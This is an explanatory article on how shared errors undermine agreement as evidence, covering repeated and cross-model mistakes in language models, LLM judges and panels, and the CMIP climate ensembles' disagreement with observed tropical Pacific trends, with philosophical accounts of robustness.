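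The researchers then tested how well several methods distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
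| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, with a second model's internal activity | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, no better than guessing. This follows almost from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible value, so the method can at best score it the same as a correct answer. The two classifiers did better, but they were trained on answers already marked as right or wrong.

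Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi examined how this affects repeated errors, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every problem eight times. If n of the answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random coincide is

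C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, if five answers are wrong and four of those are the same, C is 12/20, or 0.6.

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of problems. For the larger model, C rose from 0.10 to 0.19 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA-Diamond. C is much higher on GPQA-Diamond partly because each question has only three wrong options, while a competition problem can have hundreds of wrong answers. Agreement on a number that the model had to work out is therefore better evidence that the answer is correct than agreement on one of four options.

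Reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. But when a model did give a wrong answer, it was more likely than before to give the same one again.

### Different models with the same mistake

Two models agree on a wrong answer only if they fail on the same question and choose the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they erred independently and picked wrong options at random, about 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If instead their errors have a correlation of 0.39 and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both fail, that share rises to 8%. Researchers have measured the 0.39 correlation and the 60% rate in real models, though on different questions.

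*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared published answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

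Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's preference for particular option letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%), compared with the 38% expected under the baseline. The sample is small, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar result, choosing the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong.

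Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predict shared errors. Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. On Helm, their regression gives an agreement rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% when both models' accuracy is one standard deviation above average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points.

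The effect of a common pretrained base is less clear. A common base made reward models share errors, and a common architecture raised agreement by about 8 points on the Hugging Face questions. But *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no such effect among nine models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42.0% of the time if they had the same pretraining lineage and 43.9% of the time if they didn't. Both rates were 10 to 12 points above chance, so users cannot assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

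Kim and colleagues simulated how shared errors could affect hiring, using 20 language models that rated how well job applicants fitted a position. In the simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not account for the whole difference.

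### Models that judge or train one another

Shared errors also cause a problem when one model marks another's work, because a model that would make the same error will accept the wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity to study this. Let A be the probability that two models give the same answer to a question, averaged over all questions, and let E be the value that A would have if the models were equally accurate but independent. The similarity is

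κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, E is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42. Independent models have a κ of 0, and identical models that answer each question with certainty have a κ of 1.

The researchers had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

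Models also tended to learn less from models similar to them. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had differed more at the start. The researchers say these correlations do not establish a cause.

They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Harder questions did not explain much of this trend. Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of it, because accurate models will all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is incorrect.

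### The case for comparing models

Tan and colleagues' results also support a more favorable view of using several models. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because Tan and colleagues' science and trivia questions had no list of options, which left many more ways to be wrong, and because Llama was often right.

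Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into a method. They used five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, and a program that scores how similar two answers are in meaning. For the model whose answer the user wants to check, they calculated

- own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
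- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − own uncertainty.

As a simplification, suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same year and 0 if they do not. The model that always dates the bridge to 1933 then has no uncertainty of its own. If none of the other models gives that year, the total uncertainty is 1, all of it from cross-model disagreement. If they all give it, the total is 0.

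Total uncertainty was better than a model's own uncertainty at separating right from wrong answers, on average, in each of ten tasks. Both measures used ten answers, with two from each of five models for total uncertainty and all ten from one model for its own uncertainty. Using total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.707 to 0.746 with all tasks pooled, by 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts, and from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o on short factual questions. Self-consistency doesn't help among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, but the other models still disagreed more with the wrong answers in that group than with the right ones.

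The gains were small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers, on which models can disagree without being wrong. But the gains would also be small if the models had all learned the same misconception. The researchers acknowledge that disagreement can understate the uncertainty if all the models share training data or biases.

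*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which also favors consensus between models, describes six answers that four models all gave and that were marked wrong. Two were correct but in a different format from the answer key. Another gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram, so the models shared a choice of units more than a factual error. But on a problem about an accelerating machine, all four answered 2,500 revolutions when the correct answer was 3,536, and comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

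### Panels of recent models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their error rates averaged about 32%. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on about 0.04 in 1,000 questions (0.32⁹), but they were all wrong on 51 in 1,000.

The usual summary of such results is the effective number of independent votes,

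k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of models and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise found about two effective votes in a panel of 32 models.

Kohli's nine models were still more accurate when they all agreed. They gave the same answer to 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of those, while their majority vote was right on 72.0% of all the questions. But independent models would have been right on 99.99% of the questions they agreed on. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people, and deliberately included many questions on which people were divided, so some of these errors are debatable.

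More capable models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes, and the majority was right 93.3% of the time.

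Mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of that correlation. Suppose that two judges each err independently on 5% of pairs and 3% of the labels are wrong. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on the mislabeled pairs, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some at random and found that it was small. But they used weaker judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels matter less.

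Adding weaker models made a panel much more independent but only slightly more accurate. Six leading models amounted to 1.88 independent votes, and their majority was right 90.0% of the time. Adding five small open models raised the number of independent votes to 3.83 and the accuracy to 91.5%. A majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate than either panel, at 93.3%.

A single good model can also be more accurate than a majority vote, though identifying the best model requires an answer key. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select the correct answer, because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

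### Checks that do not depend on agreement

Running a program can correct a majority answer without adding another vote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open models and took a majority vote among each model's 16 answers to each question. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have left most of the errors uncorrected.

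They then collected eight more responses and replaced the original answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. Letting the same model reason again changed very few answers. When the model instead wrote eight programs to solve the problem, and at least six had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, about an eighth of the wrong votes, and made no right answers wrong. Running a program removes calculation errors, but a model that misunderstands the problem may write eight programs that make the same mistake.

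A more accurate second model corrected up to 9 answers per 100. But Ma and Zhang found no evidence that combining two models was better than using the more accurate one alone.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each question in several medical tests. On MedQA, a widely used test, all eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder test, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Checking a few hundred unanimous answers against an answer key would therefore show how often they are wrong on one kind of question, but the result might not hold for harder questions.

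The study then repeated each question with retrieved documents that contradicted the unanimous answer. Across three tests, the majority abandoned between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong answers, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The new information caused these changes, since an instruction to play devil's advocate, without any documents, changed none of 746 answers.

Most of the wrong answers stayed the same even with the documents, and a changed answer is not necessarily better. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and that adding the documents changes 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. Then 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones change, so the chance that the original answer was wrong is 47% if it changed, compared with 15% for all the unanimous answers. A change is therefore a good reason to consult an expert, but not to accept the new answer.

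Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, no matter how many models support the result or how similar they are. But someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

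## Climate models that agree with one another and not with the ocean

Nobody can yet check a climate projection for 2090 against observations, so climate scientists often treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence. Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, mentions a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles relying on such agreement.

A climate model is a program that calculates how energy, air and water move around the planet. It divides the atmosphere and the ocean into boxes, typically 100 to 300 kilometers wide, and applies the laws of motion and heat to them in small time steps. Because cloud formation and ocean mixing happen on scales smaller than a box, modelers estimate their overall effects with simplified formulas called parameterizations. The evidence rarely shows which formula is best, so different models use different ones.

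The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centers around the world run the same experiments on their own models and share the results. CMIP5 supplied simulations for the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and CMIP6 for the 2021 report.

Modeling centers also run a single model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which changes the timing of natural fluctuations. Averaging these runs cancels most of the fluctuations and leaves the forced response, the change that greenhouse gases and other outside influences cause in that model. Every run has the same forced response, so any error in it appears in all of them.

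### Family ties among models

CMIP collects the models that each center has built, and nobody designed it to sample the range of possible models. Some centers contribute far more than others. *ClimateSet* (2023) mentions one model with up to 97 simulations and others with only one.

Many of the models are also related. The Australian model ACCESS-CM2, for example, uses the same atmosphere component as the British HadGEM3 models. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) describes an attempt to remove near-duplicates from CMIP5. All the major components of the ACCESS models in that round came from other models. Norway's NorESM1 was very close to the American CESM1, and two Chinese models used outdated versions of CESM1's atmosphere component.

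In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti, Masson and Gettelman arranged climate models in a family tree by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Models that shared code tended to be on neighboring branches, and most CMIP5 models were close to their own predecessors. Testing a CMIP5 result on CMIP6 may therefore not be a fully independent check, as *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) points out.

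Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, estimated from errors in simulating the twentieth century that the 24 models in an older ensemble amounted to about eight independent ones. Some of the overlap came from models built at the same center, but the similarities extended across the whole ensemble. One likely reason is that computing power limits every center to grid boxes of similar size, so they all have to approximate the same small-scale processes. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) concludes that because the models share defects, their spread most likely understates the real uncertainty.

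### The temperature difference across the Pacific

Trade winds blow from east to west along the equator. In the Pacific they push warm surface water toward Indonesia, and colder water rises in the east to replace it. This creates the cold tongue, a strip of cool water that stretches from Peru into the western Pacific. The temperature difference between west and east influences rainfall and storms around the world.

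Since about 1980, the temperature difference between the western and eastern equatorial Pacific has grown, because the west has warmed while parts of the east have cooled. In most models, rising greenhouse gases instead warm the east more than the west, so the difference shrinks. Planton, Vialard and colleagues (2026) report in *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends* that fewer than 1% of simulations from the latest generation of models reproduce the growth observed over the past forty years.

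The choice of period could matter, so Byrne, Seager and Smerdon (2026), in *CMIP6 models cannot capture long-term forced changes in the tropical Pacific*, examined every trend of 20 years or longer between 1870 and 2024. They compared five sets of observations with 337 simulations from 14 CMIP6 models. The models could not match many of the long-term trends, especially those that ended recently. When a model did match, it had excessive natural fluctuations that offset a forced response in the opposite direction. In an earlier presentation of this work, *Tropical Pacific zonal SST gradient trends are outside the range of CMIP6*, Seager, Sugiura and colleagues (2025) reported that all 14 models missed every trend of 30 years or more that ended in the last ten years.

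The physical error behind this could be small. *Perturbing the Surface Energy Balance to Emulate the Historical Pattern* (2025) calculates that a difference in heating of about 3 watts per square meter between the two sides would make the simulated change agree with the observed one. For comparison, the Earth's surface absorbs an average of about 160 watts of sunlight per square meter.

One proposed cause is that the models share an error in the cold tongue. Seager and colleagues (2019), in *Strengthening tropical Pacific zonal sea surface temperature gradient*, argue that the models make the cold tongue too cold, which causes it to warm too much as greenhouse gases rise. In the real ocean, they say, cold water from below slows warming in the east. The west warms faster, the growing temperature difference strengthens the trade winds, and the winds bring up more cold water. A simple model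 without the cold bias produced a trend in the observed direction.

The error may also reinforce itself. US CLIVAR, a climate research program, summarizes a study in which the false surface warming made the upper ocean too stable in most models, so less cold water mixed upward from below than in reality.

Other proposed causes lie outside the tropical Pacific. Lin and Watanabe (2026), in *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy in the tropical Pacific warming pattern*, propose an influence from the North Atlantic. Another possible cause is the Southern Ocean, parts of which have also cooled. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle* (2026) announced the first successful simulation of the observed trend, using a model called ICON. According to Spider's Web's *Ocean wbrew ociepleniu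 stygnie* (2026), ICON's grid boxes were 5 kilometers wide in the ocean and 10 in the atmosphere, small enough to simulate large ocean eddies directly. In the simulation, the eddies carried less heat toward Antarctica, the Southern Ocean cooled, and stronger trade winds spread the cooling to the tropics.

If ICON behaved like the coarser models, it would have had less than a 1% chance of matching the trend. But the finer grid also changed how ICON simulated clouds, so the match alone does not show which improvement was responsible.

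### Natural variability and delayed warming

The rival explanation is that the models are right about greenhouse gases and natural fluctuations have so far hidden the effect. *Why the Pacific is Cooling in a Warming World* (Lee, 2026) summarizes the latest case for it, a paper by Shang-Ping Xie and colleagues. They took a model that normally fails to show the cooling and replaced its Pacific winds with the observed ones. The model then reproduced the cooling. They also found warming 100 to 200 meters below the surface in the western Pacific, which they regard as a fingerprint of slow natural cycles. They expect the cooling to end and the ocean to move toward the models' projections.

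The wind experiment shows that the model's ocean responds realistically to wind, but not why the winds strengthened. If greenhouse gases strengthened them and the models fail to reproduce this, supplying the observed winds would still correct the error.

Planton and colleagues tested whether the models have too little natural variability. Models rarely produce extreme El Niños, during which the temperature difference across the Pacific can almost vanish. Correcting for this raised the share of simulations that reproduced the observed strengthening from less than 1% to about 5%. That 5% is the chance of such a strengthening if the models have the forced response right, not the probability that they do. Suppose the chance would be 50% if the real forced response were a strengthening. The observations would then favor that hypothesis by ten to one, and a scientist who had favored the models'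 response by ten to one beforehand would now consider the two equally likely.

Some studies are more favorable to the models. *Enhanced warming constrained by past trends in equatorial Pacific sea surface temperature* (2020) found that natural variability could produce the observed trend. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* reports that a few CMIP6 simulations match the eastern Pacific temperature trend from 1970 to 2022. But that study averages over a region from 20° south to 20° north, which makes errors in the narrow cold tongue harder to see.

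Both explanations may be partly right. *An Emerging Pacific Climate Change Pattern*, by Jiang, Seager and Cane, separates the observed changes into two patterns. One is a broad wedge of warmer or cooler water that comes and goes over decades. The other is a narrow band of cooling along the equator that has grown since the mid-1950s, which they attribute to climate change. The trend since 1980 combines the two. In Aronsohn's *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific* (2025), Seager says that the gap between models and observations has grown over 27 years, although many scientists had expected it to close.

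The strengthening could also be a temporary effect of greenhouse gases. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Researchers Identify Three Phases of Climate Change in the Tropical Pacific* describes 280 runs of one model in which researchers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide. After a few years of random fluctuations, the eastern Pacific cooled relative to its surroundings. After several decades, it began to warm faster than the west. Montanari (2026), in *Equatorial Pacific Warming Pattern Mitigated by Slow Ocean Adjustment*, describes another study in which the temperature difference also grew and then shrank.

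If that is what is happening, the models may be right about the long run but wrong about the timing. They agree more about the future than about the past. In *Greenhouse gas and aerosol forcings contribute differently to changes* (2026), Byrne, Seager and Smerdon found that even the models that showed a slight strengthening in the past showed a weakening under most future scenarios, with the switch at roughly the present day.

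The next few decades should help to show which explanation is right. Xie and colleagues expect the eastern cooling to end, while Jiang, Seager and Cane expect the narrow band to keep growing even if the natural cycle reverses. The current El Niño began in June 2026, and forecasters expect it to become the strongest on record (McSweeney and Dunne, 2026, *How the 'super El Niño' will reshape the world's weather*). It will not settle the question, because El Niños warm the east and may make a trend calculated up to 2027 look weaker in either case.

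### Global mean warming

The models also agree that greenhouse gases warm the planet as a whole, and here the measurements support them. Lloyd describes 58 simulations of the twentieth century by 14 models. On average, the simulations warmed by about 0.8°C, in line with observations. Another 19 simulations, by five models, included only natural influences such as volcanoes. They also agreed with one another but were too cool, so measurements were needed to show which group was right.

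Matching past warming is a weak test of a climate model when its developers already know how much warming occurred. The climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl pointed out in 2007 that models with a stronger response to carbon dioxide tended to include more cooling from air pollution. Models that projected different amounts of future warming could therefore all match the past.

Old forecasts are a better test because nobody could adjust them to the outcome. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. Some of the others had misjudged future emissions, an error more about economies than about climate. After the researchers allowed for such errors, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

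This is good evidence for the direction and approximate size of the warming, but the models agree less about the exact amount. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) compares the warming in a set of CMIP6 models with the IPCC's own assessment for several emissions scenarios. The table gives the median warming toward the end of the century, in °C above the late-nineteenth-century level, with the 5–95% range in parentheses.

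| Emissions scenario | CMIP6 models | IPCC assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 2.3 (1.5–3.0) | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 3.1 (2.3–4.1) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 4.3 (3.2–5.7) | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) |

The IPCC's estimates are lower because it combined the models with observed warming and other evidence instead of taking their spread at face value.

The same ensemble can do well on global warming and badly on the Pacific difference because the two depend on different parts of the models. Global warming depends mainly on how much energy the planet gains, while the Pacific difference depends on where winds and currents move that energy. An error of a few watts per square metre between two regions can reverse the trend in the Pacific difference with little effect on the global total.

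A cool eastern Pacific slows global warming, because the ocean absorbs more heat and low clouds reflect more sunlight. Global warming will speed up if this pattern reverses as the models project, but if it persists, the models' global projections may be somewhat too high.

### Premises that would make agreement count

Philosophers of science call a result robust when different methods or models all produce it. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asks what would have to be true for such agreement to support a prediction about the future climate.

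One argument is that if all the models in an ensemble agree and at least one of them is right, the shared answer must be right. This requires evidence that the ensemble contains such a model, for instance because it covers every plausible way of building one. Other arguments claim only that agreement should raise confidence. They may assume that the models err independently and are each right more often than not, that they are a fair sample of possible models, or that they would be less likely to agree on a false prediction than on a true one. Parker also considers whether agreement makes a claim more secure, so that it would still stand if one of its assumptions failed. Parker concludes that scientists cannot show that present-day climate models meet the conditions these arguments require.

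If the real forced response in the Pacific is a strengthening, almost none of the ensemble's models may have it right, and their common ancestry makes a shared error easy to explain. Parker's objection applies equally to their agreement on global warming, since the models and their ancestry are the same. Parker still considers the expectation of a warmer world well founded, but the support for it has to come from something besides the models' agreement.

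Lloyd tries to say what that support is. The argument concerns models with a common "causal core", in this case the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat. It has four premises:

- Models with this core but different parameterizations all produce the same result.
- Independent evidence supports the core.
- Observations confirm the result.
- Some evidence supports each of the varying parameterizations, though none is known to be the best.

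Lloyd concludes that the core gains support, and that its predictions gain support through it.

Global warming satisfies these premises fairly well. Laboratory experiments since the nineteenth century have shown that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and the measured warming matches the simulations. The third premise fails in the Pacific, where the observed trend is the opposite of the simulated one. Natural variability could explain this mismatch without any fault in the models, but the observations would still not confirm the models' result. The mismatch is only weak evidence against the basic greenhouse physics, because the suspected errors are in how the models treat winds, clouds and ocean mixing.

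Gluck (2023), in *Robustness of Climate Models*, argues that Parker and Lloyd do not really disagree. Parker asks whether agreement makes a prediction more likely to be true, and Lloyd asks whether a type of model deserves confidence. Gluck illustrates this with election forecasts. If three models all rely on the economy, with slightly different weights, and predict the same winner, their agreement adds little support for that prediction. Someone who wants to use such a model in future elections needs evidence that the economy sways voters.

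### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* explains how agreement can add support even when the methods are closely related. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other kinds of pollen in case the cause was peculiar to the first, then minerals in case it was a vital force in living matter. The particles kept moving. The experiments were far from independent, since they used much the same equipment, but each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier results had left open.

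In Schupbach's account, a new result R supports a hypothesis H over a rival H′ under certain conditions. Both must explain the earlier agreement, and they must compete, so that accepting one removes the reason to accept the other. H must also lead one to expect R from the new method, while H′ leads one to expect that R will not appear. R must then appear. Schupbach measures how well H explains R by

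E = [P(H | R) − P(H | not R)] / [P(H | R) + P(H | not R)],

which runs from −1 to 1.

For the Pacific, let H be that greenhouse gases really weaken the temperature difference, and H′ that they do so only in models with a cold bias. Suppose these are the only possibilities and are equally likely after the first ten models. Suppose also that an eleventh model with the same bias has a 95% chance of showing the weakening under either hypothesis. Its agreement then leaves the odds even, and E is 0. Now suppose instead that the eleventh model lacks the bias, and has a 95% chance of showing the weakening under H but only a 10% chance under H′. If it shows the weakening, the odds become 9.5 to 1 in favor of H, and E is 0.89.

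The 337 simulations mostly resemble the eleventh model with the bias. When researchers changed a suspected feature, as in the simple model without the cold bias and in ICON, the result changed too. That is evidence for H′ or a similar rival, although ICON differs from older models in too many ways to single out the cold tongue as the cause.

The case for greenhouse warming has survived many more such tests. If one cloud formula were responsible for the warming, models with different formulas should not all show it. Lloyd notes that simple models also show it, as do methods that don't use climate models. If the sun were responsible, the upper atmosphere should have warmed along with the lower, but measurements show that it cooled.

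Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the results come from models instead of experiments. One difficulty is that a new climate model may drop one doubtful assumption while keeping many others. The method also rules out only the rival explanations that someone has thought to test. For example, modelers could not test for an effect of ocean eddies while every model in the ensemble was too coarse to simulate them.

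Dethier draws a different lesson from Parker's objection. If the weakness lies in relying on agreement, and not in the models themselves, scientists may learn more by using the models in other ways. For example, the wind experiment by Xie and colleagues used a single model and narrowed the question to why the trade winds had strengthened.
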